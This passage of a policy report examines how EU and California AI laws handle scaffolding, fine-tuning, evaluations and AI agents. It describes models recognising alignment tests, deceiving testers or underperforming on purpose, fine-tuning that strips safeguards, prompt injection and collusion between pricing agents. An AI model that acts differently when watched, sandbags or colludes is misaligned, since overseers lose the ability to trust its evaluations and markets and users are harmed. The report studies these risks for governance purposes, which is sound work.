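Scaffolds also affect costs. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of 18 models running in different scaffolds. In the most extreme cases, a specialised scaffold matched a general one's accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. A job that cost $1,000 during a developer's test could cost a customer $10. In their data, scaffolds explained more of the variation in performance at a given price than models did. However, they compared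 most scaffolds with one general-purpose scaffold, and the specialised ones may have suited their benchmarks too closely to work as well elsewhere.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that protecting scaffolds from theft may be as important as protecting weights. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights, but has no equivalent requirement for scaffolds.

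### How far the base model still sets the limit

Better software around a model does not always improve its results. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared two commercial coding scaffolds with the simpler ones METR normally uses. It compared them by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI agent completes half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did about as well in Claude Code as in METR's basic loop. GPT-5 probably did slightly worse in Codex than in METR's scaffold, although neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its result.

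These commercial products are designed for a person to check in on the work, and METR's tests have no such person. GPT-5 sometimes ended a task by offering further help when there was no user to respond. But the result suggests that a competent tester with a plain scaffold can find much of what a polished product will achieve.

Extra computing cannot replace ability that a model lacks. McFadyen and colleagues also used results from a simulated 32-step cyberattack, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model tested, stopped improving before it ran out of tokens, apparently because the remaining steps were beyond it. With large token budgets, newer models in the study generally solved harder problems, and did so more reliably. Davidson and colleagues had likewise found that some techniques work only on sufficiently large models.

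Goemans and colleagues accept that many of the best-known gains from building systems around models were made with frontier or near-frontier models. One example is Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that found a previously unknown software flaw. But they argue that improvements outside the model let more people reach a dangerous level of ability, even if the highest level still depends on the base model.

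Defenders of model rules are right that training largely determines how far later additions can go, but a test before release may not find that limit. If newer models make better use of extra computing power, a test with a fixed, modest computing budget will underestimate them by more than it underestimated older models.

A developer can still anticipate many additions. The UK researchers deliberately used simple methods, which any frontier company could copy, and a company can spend far more on elicitation than most of its customers. How much effort the law requires is a separate matter. Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what someone with given resources could achieve in a given time, rather than looking for an absolute limit. For example, a developer might test what a small criminal group could do with $50,000 and three months, then repeat the test as scaffolds improve.

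A safety buffer can cover some of what the tests miss. If a model becomes dangerous when it scores 60% on some test, and the developer expects later additions to contribute up to 15 points, it should strengthen its safeguards when the model scores 45%. But the recent results are little help in choosing the size of the buffer, since it would be close to zero on METR's evidence and nearly 30 points on Starace's.

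Scaffolds may have less effect on how safely a model behaves than on what it can do. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested six frontier models in four configurations. According to Starace, the effects on measured safety were small when the questions kept the same format. But the effects varied between benchmarks, so a developer could not safely assume that one good result would apply to every kind of harm.

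### Fine-tuning and lost safeguards

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour much more than a scaffold does. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes several earlier studies that found this. In some, a few hundred harmful examples or fewer were enough to remove a model's safeguards, and in at least one the model kept its other abilities. Training a model to misbehave in one narrow way also made it misbehave on unrelated questions. Harmless data can weaken safeguards too, as Williams and colleagues noted, so a developer that only screens its customers' data for harmful material will miss some of the data that weakens them. Researchers were still trying to explain the effect of harmless data as of *When Safety Routing Breaks* (September 2026).

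Tests of what a model can do may remain useful after fine-tuning, especially if the testers have already got past its refusals. A developer that knows its model can help design a weapon knows what someone could get from it without safeguards. But a test showing that the model refuses such requests may no longer apply once a customer has fine-tuned it. A hospital supplier that checked only whether fine-tuning had improved triage ratings would not find out whether the model still refused dangerous requests.

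### The EU's one-third guideline

The supplier would probably not have to run any safety tests under the EU's rules for models. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original model.

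Suppose the original developer trained its model with 3 × 10^25 operations, and the hospital supplier fine-tunes it with 10^21. The threshold is a third of the developer's figure, or 10^25, so the supplier would have to use 10,000 times as much computing to reach it. If the supplier could neither find out nor estimate the developer's figure, it would use a fallback threshold of about 3.3 × 10^24, which is still more than 3,000 times the computing it used.

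Removing safeguards can take much less computing than that. The Commission's guidelines estimate training compute for many language models by multiplying the number of parameters, which are mostly weights, by the number of training tokens and then by 6. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one pass through 300 examples of 1,000 tokens each would take:

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (300 × 1,000) = 1.8 × 10^17 operations

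This is more than 50 million times below the threshold of 10^25.

The draft guidelines set a much lower threshold, about 3 × 10^21 operations, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. That would have covered some larger fine-tuning projects but not the supplier's. Even a much lower threshold would miss the dangerous cases unless it also covered a vast number of harmless ones, because the amount of computing used in a small fine-tune is a very poor predictor of its effect on safeguards.

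The Commission set the threshold high because it expects a modification of that size to change systemic risk in ways the original provider could not reasonably foresee. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller changes, and providers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. Studies have repeatedly shown that fine-tuning weakens safeguards, so a developer could hardly call this effect unforeseeable.

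If customers fine-tune the model on the developer's servers, the developer can retest the modified versions, as Williams and colleagues proposed. The guidelines suggest that control of the weights may help determine who counts as the modifier in such cases.

The guidelines use the one-third compute threshold only as an indicator, and the underlying test includes whether systemic risk changes significantly. The European Commission could therefore argue that someone who strips the safeguards from a powerful model becomes its provider, however little computing it takes. But the Commission has made this harder to argue by telling companies in its FAQ that they become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed one third. Neither document is binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union would ultimately decide.

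A modifier that becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model must meet all the duties for such models. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold and describes the threshold as mainly a rule for the future. Separately, the hospital supplier will have duties for its triage tool once the high-risk rules apply.

### What SB 53 counts

The same original model would not be a frontier model under California's SB 53, because 3 × 10^25 operations is below the law's threshold of 10^26. But SB 53 also counts later training that "the developer applies". If the developer used another 8 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26, and the law would cover both the model and the developer.

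The result may differ if another company did the additional training, because a frontier developer must meet the threshold with its own computing. The first company would have used 3 × 10^25 operations and the second 8 × 10^25, so probably neither would qualify, even though the finished model would be just as capable. A court might count the first company's training towards the second company's total, but the law's wording makes that reading difficult.

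SB 53 also omits modifications that use little computing power, such as a customer's fine-tuning or a better scaffold. The California Assembly's summary of an earlier bill, SB 1047, defined post-training modifications to include tools and other software. SB 53's findings state that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in the future and require further legislation.

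### Why training compute is becoming a weaker proxy

Models can perform better when they use more computing to answer a question, which weakens the link between training compute and capability. Neither the EU nor California counts the computing that a customer uses to get answers. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo adds that the EU's system depends in practice on regulators knowing a small group of leading developers. If many smaller companies can produce frontier capabilities by other means, knowing that group will no longer be enough.

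Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger "parent", also causes problems. Under the EU guidelines, the smaller model's total includes the computing used to produce its unpublished training data, even data the developer discards, but not the computing used to train the parent. A developer could therefore train a parent with 3 × 10^25 operations and then make a smaller model whose total is 5 × 10^24, half the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

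Davidson and colleagues estimated that one method of learning from a larger model improves performance about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. If that held for today's models, which their study did not show, a smaller model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations would perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25. The Commission could still designate the smaller model as a systemic-risk model, but only if officials noticed it.

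The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" and says it will look for other measures, but it is keeping compute for now because providers can estimate it fairly easily. The 2026 results do not remove this advantage, and they show that newer base models still matter a great deal. The results are a reason to use designation more and to retest models after release.

### How to settle the dispute

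Researchers could settle much of this disagreement by testing the same weights again after release. They would record a model's results on dangerous tasks at release, then repeat the tests six and twelve months later with the best scaffolds then available. They would also test a newer model with both the old and the new scaffolds. Each comparison would cover the same range of token budgets, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend for comparing generations of models.

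Suppose an old model scores 40% with the scaffold available at its release and 55% with one built a year later, while a new model scores 65% with the old scaffold and 85% with the new one. Switching to the new model adds 25 or 30 points, depending on the scaffold, and switching to the new scaffold adds 15 or 20, depending on the model. The base model would matter more, but a test of the old model at release would still have missed the 15 points that the later scaffold added.

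If developers had to state their safety buffers at release, these tests would show whether the buffers were large enough. If results repeatedly stayed within the buffers, that would support relying mainly on tests before release. If results often exceeded them, there would be a strong case for requiring developers to retest old models and for placing duties on the few companies whose scaffolds add the most. METR made a small start by comparing scaffolds, but it tested only two models and did not focus on dangerous tasks.

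Researchers need to measure safeguards separately, by fine-tuning a model as ordinary customers do and then testing both its refusals and its abilities. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) argues for considering the two together. Fine-tuning can make a model's answers harmless by making it less competent, without making it better at refusing.

Asset gain will probably remain the least certain. Only an organisation that holds the restricted material can measure what it adds, and a government that found a large gain might have good reasons not to publish the result.

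## Whether legally required tests measure harm in real settings

Even a test that revealed everything a model can do would not measure how often people come to harm. A model may identify the right diagnosis but fail to explain it to a worried patient, or describe a dangerous laboratory procedure that an amateur cannot carry out. A law that relies on tests of models therefore needs some way to infer outcomes from test results.

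### What the EU's code of practice asks for

The most detailed testing rules are in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which developers can voluntarily follow to meet the AI Act's duties. The chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. Developers that don't sign the code must still meet the Act's duties another way, and following the code doesn't conclusively prove compliance.

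A developer must always assess four risks:

- helping people cause chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do.

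The developer must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code's examples include risks to public mental health, privacy and non-discrimination. But the developer has to analyse such a risk further only if it is systemic under the AI Act's definition, which requires it to be specific to the most advanced models.

The code then lists sources of these risks. They include a model's capabilities (what it can do, such as finding security flaws), its propensities (what it tends to do, such as inventing information or ignoring the law) and its affordances (the conditions that allow it to act, such as access to tools). The part of the list on affordances also includes the level of human oversight, the number of users and the vulnerability of the surrounding social environment. Developers must therefore consider much of what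 surrounds a model, as far as they can reasonably foresee it, even though the chapter is officially about models and not systems.

The tests must use state-of-the-art elicitation. A developer has to match both the skill of likely misusers and the scaffolds and tools that ordinary customers are likely to give the model. This should capture some of the gains from scaffolding that a test of the bare model would miss.

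Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified after an early search. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. In practice, testing time may be shrinking. Some testers said they were getting far less time with models before release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

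Developers must keep monitoring a model after release, including in any product they build on it and sell. They choose the methods, which might include user feedback, rewards for finding faults or conversations with affected groups. They must also give some outside researchers free access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards, and normally cannot delay the researchers' findings by more than 30 business days. A material change in a model's tools, computing or uses is a reason for developers to update the risk report they send to officials.

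### Who sets the threshold

California's SB 53 and the EU's code both let each company set its own thresholds. Under the code, a company divides each of the four main risks into tiers, explains how it will use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and applies a safety margin. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level, but two developers could still set different limits on acceptable risk.

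SB 53 and the EU's code differ mainly in how much freedom they give companies over testing. Suppose one developer spends two days testing a model for hacking skills with a basic scaffold, and another spends four weeks with a strong scaffold and outside evaluators. Both could comply with SB 53 if each did the testing its own framework promised, but the first would almost certainly fall short of the EU's code.

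The code also ties the thresholds for its four main risks to model capabilities. A developer may add other measures, such as estimates of risk, but it can't rely only on a measure of harm to people. This is sensible for weapons, because measuring harm would mean waiting until people had been hurt. It is less suitable for manipulation, because a model's persuasiveness in a test may not predict well what happens when it talks to millions of people about many other things.

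### Three layers of evaluation

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, proposed a way to sort such tests. They work at Google DeepMind, and they drew on system safety engineering and on the abstraction traps that Selbst and colleagues described. Their term "sociotechnical evaluation" means assessing an AI system together with the people, institutions and conditions in which it is used. It has three layers:

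1. Capability evaluation examines the technology, including its training data, outputs and filters. For a triage tool, testers might check how often it rates written cases correctly.
2. Human interaction evaluation examines what happens when people use it. Testers might compare nurses who have the tool with nurses who don't, and check whether it works equally well for all of them.
3. Systemic impact evaluation examines effects on an institution, the economy or society. A hospital might find that patients with one kind of illness now wait longer, even though each nurse's decisions look reasonable.

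The layers overlap, and testers can work on them in any order. The third layer is the hardest to test, because hospitals and societies change for many reasons at once, and some effects appear only after many people have started using a system. Weidinger and colleagues suggest looking for early clues in forecasts and comparable technologies.

They also collected all the evaluations of social and ethical harm that they and their reviewers knew of by 10 October 2023. Most belonged to the first layer, and few covered human interaction or systemic impact. Coverage was uneven even within the first layer. Of the 83 evaluations of harms such as stereotyping and toxic language, 17% dealt only with gender and occupation or similar biases. The survey is three years old and was not exhaustive, so it is weak evidence of how tests are distributed now.

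The table places the main legal requirements in these layers. The entries for the EU apply to developers that have signed the code.

| Requirement | Layer | EU code | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test what the model can do | Capability | Required, with strong elicitation | Large developers choose the tests |
| Test safeguards against attack | Mostly capability | Required where the developer relies on them | Depends on the company's framework |
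| Study people using the model | Human interaction | Optional | Optional |
| Estimate how likely and severe harm is | Systemic impact, by prediction | Required for each systemic risk | Large developers choose the method, for catastrophic risk only |
| Monitor the model after release | Human interaction and systemic impact | Required, but developers choose the methods | Depends on the company's framework |
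| Report incidents | Human interaction and systemic impact | Required for serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health | Required for critical safety incidents |

So neither law requires the second layer before release. The EU's code mentions "human uplift studies", which measure how much a model helps people do something, but only as one example alongside question sets and simulated attacks. It does require "external validity", meaning that a test should be a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. But a developer may be able to show this by documenting how the test differs from the real world, without measuring how much the difference matters.

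The AI Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems are closer to the second layer, but they would probably not apply when someone at home asks a general chatbot about a headache.

### Medical advice at home

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested the chatbot case with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone at home has to decide whether to seek care. For each scenario, they agreed on the best of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each scenario.

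The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The fourth used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Each group gave 600 answers.

Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

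The transcripts show that participants often didn't mention some symptoms, so the models named a relevant condition in only about 66% to 73% of conversations. Many participants then left correct suggestions out of their answers. This is partly understandable, because the models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation and only about a third were right.

The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

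The most important result for the law is that the tests that might have predicted these failures did so poorly. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 questions in the style of medical licensing exams, all on conditions from the scenarios. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%, and the two sets of scores were largely unrelated. When other language models played the patients, they did better than the human participants, and their results were only weakly related to the participants' results.

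All three models are old, and a current model might ask better questions and explain its answers more clearly. The participants were also imagining an illness, and someone in real pain might describe it in more detail or in less. So the figures are weak evidence of how much today's chatbots help sick people, but much better evidence that a developer cannot assume a model with a high exam score will do as well with users.

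### Novices in a laboratory

Developers take biological weapons more seriously than almost any other risk, partly because models do well on written biology tests. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) examined whether models that do well on these tests can also help a beginner do the physical work.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.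 The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was whether participants completed all three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. More participants with AI succeeded at keeping cells alive (68.8% compared with 55.3%), though this could also have been chance. More of them also reached almost every intermediate step.

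The models were least useful for tasks that required exact details, and they frequently suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

AI may still have helped. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the control group to finish the central tasks, but so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. A later analysis that combined the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Under that range, if 10% of novices could do a task without AI, between about 7% and 26% could do it with AI.

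Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. A determined group might include someone with training, and would probably use newer models with better tools. But a real attempt would also require setting up a laboratory and obtaining materials, which the trial left out and which would make the attempt harder. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

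### When an overestimate is useful

In both trials, people got less out of the models than written tests had suggested. This makes a model more dangerous than its score suggests when people need the ability being tested, because a patient, for example, doesn't get the good advice. It makes the model less dangerous when people might abuse the ability, for example to make a weapon.

For catastrophic misuse, this is a fairly good argument for the laws' reliance on capability tests. If testers try hard and still can't get a model to explain how to grow a pathogen, nobody needs an eight-week trial to see that it would be little help to a beginner. If the model can explain it, the developer may take precautions that turn out to be excessive. That burdens legitimate researchers, but taking too few precautions would be worse. However, the argument works only if the test measures something close to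 the most a model can do, including with later additions.

The argument fails for products that people depend on. A medical chatbot needs to work for someone who forgets to mention a symptom, so its best performance on a perfectly written case is the wrong thing to measure. Better-informed answers can even cause harm. Counting correct answers would not have revealed any problem with the plain GPT-4 that held pupils back in the Turkish school trial.

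Requiring a human trial before every release would still be difficult. Hong and colleagues' trial took eight weeks, twice the 20 business days in the EU's code, and OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models before it ended. The results came out six months later. Developers could instead run such trials at intervals and use them to check which quick tests predict outcomes.

A company that sells a chatbot for one purpose can test it more easily, since it knows roughly who will use it and what for. Bean and colleagues recommend testing with a varied group of real users before any public release in health care. A requirement to do so fits most naturally in a rule on medical products. It would be much harder to apply to a general model, whose developer would have to repeat the tests for law, tax and every other subject people ask about.

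### Models that suspect a test

A test can also misrepresent real use because the model treats it as a test. The UK's AI Security Institute examined a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, according to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

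The figure does not show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test, but it makes good behaviour hard to interpret. At that rate, testers would need about 2,500 runs to get 100 in which the model did not raise the possibility of a test. Even those 100 might be unusual, for example because the tasks were very simple, and the model could have had a suspicion that did not appear in its written reasoning. Korzekwa's 2023 story of digital organisms that stopped copying themselves during tests was an analogy for models that recognise a test and change their behaviour. There is now direct evidence of the recognition.

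The problem is worse for propensities than for capabilities. A model that solves a hard hacking exercise has shown that it can, whether or not it suspected a test, but a model that declines to steal a password may have declined only because it suspected someone was watching. The EU's code covers both cases in principle, since it requires developers to minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers, including by deliberately underperforming. It does not specify how, and no known method can rule out such deception.

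Monitoring after release avoids some of this because the situations are real. Companies commonly have one AI model check another's actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works. But the AI Security Institute reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. Under the code, a developer should tell officials if a model's reasoning becomes harder for people to read, so officials at least know that one safeguard has become less reliable.

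### What outside reviewers made of Anthropic's evidence

Someone has to judge what test results imply about risk, and the developer usually does so first. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026, for example, covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low.

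In its review of that part of the report, published on 20 October 2026, METR tentatively agreed with the conclusion but not with much of the reasoning. METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk.

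If limited ability is the main reason for thinking a model safe, that reason weakens as models become more capable, and METR doubted that Anthropic's methods would show when it no longer held. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led it to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR had disagreed in a similar way before. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 report, found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic deserves some credit for giving a critic access to unpublished material both times.

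SB 53 does not require anyone outside a company to check whether the evidence supports its risk assessments. Illinois's audits will mainly check whether a company followed its own rules, and Anthropic could have followed all of its rules and still drawn too strong a conclusion. The EU's code comes closer to requiring such a check, because officials receive the developer's full justification for releasing a model, along with any available reports from outside evaluators. The officials would need staff with METR's skills to make good use of these documents.

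### Harms the catastrophe laws leave out

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI under their states' consumer protection laws. They coordinated the cases and used the same outside lawyers but filed separately, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that the states accuse ChatGPT of giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to commit suicide.

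The states argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced some users' delusions (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

Even if they are, SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to assess these harms, which fall outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk for the same reasons a triage tool's delays do.

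The EU's code is less clear. It names public mental health as something developers should consider, but much weaker models can also flatter a distressed teenager, so the risk may not be specific to the most advanced ones. The risk also doesn't fit well under harmful manipulation, which concerns the strategic targeting of large populations or important people. The code does require developers to report such cases after harm occurs, within 10 days of learning that their model's involvement led to a death and within 15 days for serious harm to someone's mental or physical health.

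Supporters of the frontier laws can answer that these laws are deliberately narrow. The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter, including Markus Anderljung, assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, they asked the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. A rule for so few companies would be a poor way to protect people from chatbots in general, since hundreds of smaller firms can offer one. Other laws already apply, and the attorneys general were able to sue under them without a definition of a frontier model.

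Consumer protection law is a good answer to the complaint that SB 53 ignores suicide, but it mostly acts after people have come to harm and does not tell a developer to study long conversations with vulnerable users before release. Such a study would belong to Weidinger and colleagues' second layer, which the frontier laws leave optional. Developers might also trace the harm to the model itself, because a tendency to agree with users can come from training as well as from product design.

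Large penalties can make companies run such studies even when no rule specifically requires them. The eight states suing OpenAI are following an approach that won $942 million from Meta, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*. *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that they also want courts to order safeguards for ChatGPT. Such an order could require more of OpenAI than any of the frontier laws do, but it would not bind the company's competitors.

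## Whether the laws reach AI agents and interacting agents

The states' lawsuits against OpenAI concern what a chatbot told people. An AI agent can also place orders, change files and deal with other companies' software. The EU AI Act doesn't define AI agents, but according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act's existing definitions "are sufficient to cover AI agents". An agent typically contains a general-purpose model, and its interface makes it a system, so the rules for models and systems both apply.

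The Commission singles out the Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, which may require companies to build safeguards into their agents. It also says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can decide whether officials designate it as a systemic-risk model. But it calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary" and has invited bids from outside experts to help evaluate the safety of agents.

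### How the EU's duties add up

The developer of a model and the company that builds an agent on it have separate duties. Nannini and colleagues explain that the agent builder's duties depend much more on where the agent works, what it does to the outside world and whose rights it affects than on its internal design.

A customer-service agent that issues refunds, for example, mostly has to meet transparency and data protection rules. It can become high-risk if a bank uses it in credit decisions. A coding agent may also come under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, if its code goes into such products. Nannini and colleagues therefore advise providers to start by listing every action an agent can take, every system it connects to and everyone it affects.

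They also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. Once the high-risk rules apply, the provider could not lawfully sell such an agent, so the Act does reach it.

### Five gaps in the AI Act

*The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) accepts that the Act applies to agents in principle, but argues that it falls short in practice on performance, misuse, privacy, equity and oversight.

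High-risk systems must be accurate and robust, but accuracy requires a right answer, and an agent that divides a limited housing budget among applicants has no single right answer. Robustness fits agents better, although the Act illustrates it mainly with backups and fail-safe plans. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and managed stock, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal and gave away a games console. A backup system would not have prevented these mistakes, because they were not caused by a technical failure.

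The most specific duties on misuse fall on the developers of systemic-risk models, while companies that build agents have only general cybersecurity duties. The Act's examples of attacks include poisoned training data and "adversarial examples" but not prompt injection. This omission is probably less serious than it looks, because an adversarial example is an input designed to cause a model to make a mistake, and a regulator could reasonably count a prompt injection, such as instructions hidden in a web page, as one.

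The AI Act's data rules are written for a fixed set of data that a company can check before sale, but an agent keeps collecting data as it works, which creates a privacy problem. Stanford HAI (2026) gives the example of an AI travel agent that combines a user's preferences, willingness to pay and stored card details across several services. However, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation still applies, so a gap in the AI Act is not necessarily a gap in EU law.

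Gardhouse and Oueslati raise two concerns about equity. The first is that agents may mostly benefit people who can afford good ones, which a safety law could do little about. The second is that agents may make unfair decisions. They criticize the Act's main tool for addressing this, an assessment of effects on fundamental rights, because it leaves out private employers and happens only periodically, although how an agent makes decisions may change between assessments.

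Oversight is the hardest of the five. A person must be able to stop a high-risk system, but stopping an agent does not cancel the orders it has already placed, and halting it halfway through a job may leave things worse. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that people who can only react will often be too late. Because the Act requires oversight to be "effective", providers may have to build in controls that work before the agent acts. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) proposes software that checks each proposed action, sends some to a person for approval and records the decision, but this works only if the software requests approval at the right moments.

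Most of these criticisms concern the rules for high-risk systems, so it matters which agents count as high-risk. *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, April 2026) argues that a general-purpose agent is not high-risk until someone gives it a high-risk purpose, such as screening job applicants. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the Commission's draft guidelines, published in May, would instead treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the rest of the material showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. If the Commission keeps this position, the maker of an ordinary office agent could have far more duties than the Act's list of uses suggests.

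Even then, the company that uses the agent would have fairly light duties. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that deployers choose an agent's tools and permissions, yet their only duties relevant to its performance are to monitor it and keep logs.

### Overseeing the layer that coordinates agents

Companies often divide a job among several specialised agents because small agents are cheaper to build, test and reuse. An "orchestration" layer, which is software that usually runs on a language model, assigns the tasks, passes files between agents, deals with contradictory results and decides when to ask a person. Hacker and Holweg want regulators to pay more attention to this layer because a bad decision there can spread to every agent it supervises.

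Suppose a coordinating agent asks one agent to find a supplier, another to check the price and a third to pay. All three can do their tasks correctly and the money can still go to a fraudster, if the coordinator never asked anyone to check that the supplier was real. Hacker and Holweg therefore recommend testing agents in the settings where they will work. For high-risk uses, they would also require scheduled human reviews, with minimum intervals and a written record of the results.

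When a customer turns an AI system into a high-risk one, the system's original provider has a duty to help the customer. Hacker and Holweg also want to extend this duty to the developer of the underlying model, because that developer has the information about the training data.

This would help when one company coordinates all the agents. When agents from different companies meet, there may be no coordinator to oversee.

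### How interacting agents fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways groups of agents fail. In miscoordination, agents want the same outcome but choose incompatible ways of reaching it. In conflict, agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for some of them and worse for none. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, such as sellers keeping prices high.

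Researchers used simulated cars to test how AI models can fail to coordinate. They fine-tuned one GPT-3.5 model on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. The models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations (5%) before fine-tuning and in 31 of 40 (77.5%) afterwards. Testing each model against its own country's rules would not have revealed the problem. The experiment shows how two well-trained models can fail together, but the figure does not predict how often real agents will fail, because the researchers built the clash into the experiment and the models are old.

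Hammond and colleagues illustrate conflict with a study in which 15 language models managed shared resources, such as fish in a lake. Even the best models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Their example of collusion comes from the German petrol market. After stations adopted pricing algorithms, profit margins rose by 28% in places where two stations competed.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI agents set prices over many rounds. The agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model. The researchers instructed some agents to be patient, meaning that they valued future profits, and others to be short-sighted.

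| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's prices | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The agents' tendency to collude depended heavily on their instructions, their data and the other sellers. Testing a single agent would not reveal this tendency, and testing two identical agents could greatly overstate or understate collusion in a real market. Testing every combination isn't practical, because twenty different agents can form 190 pairs and 15,504 groups of five.

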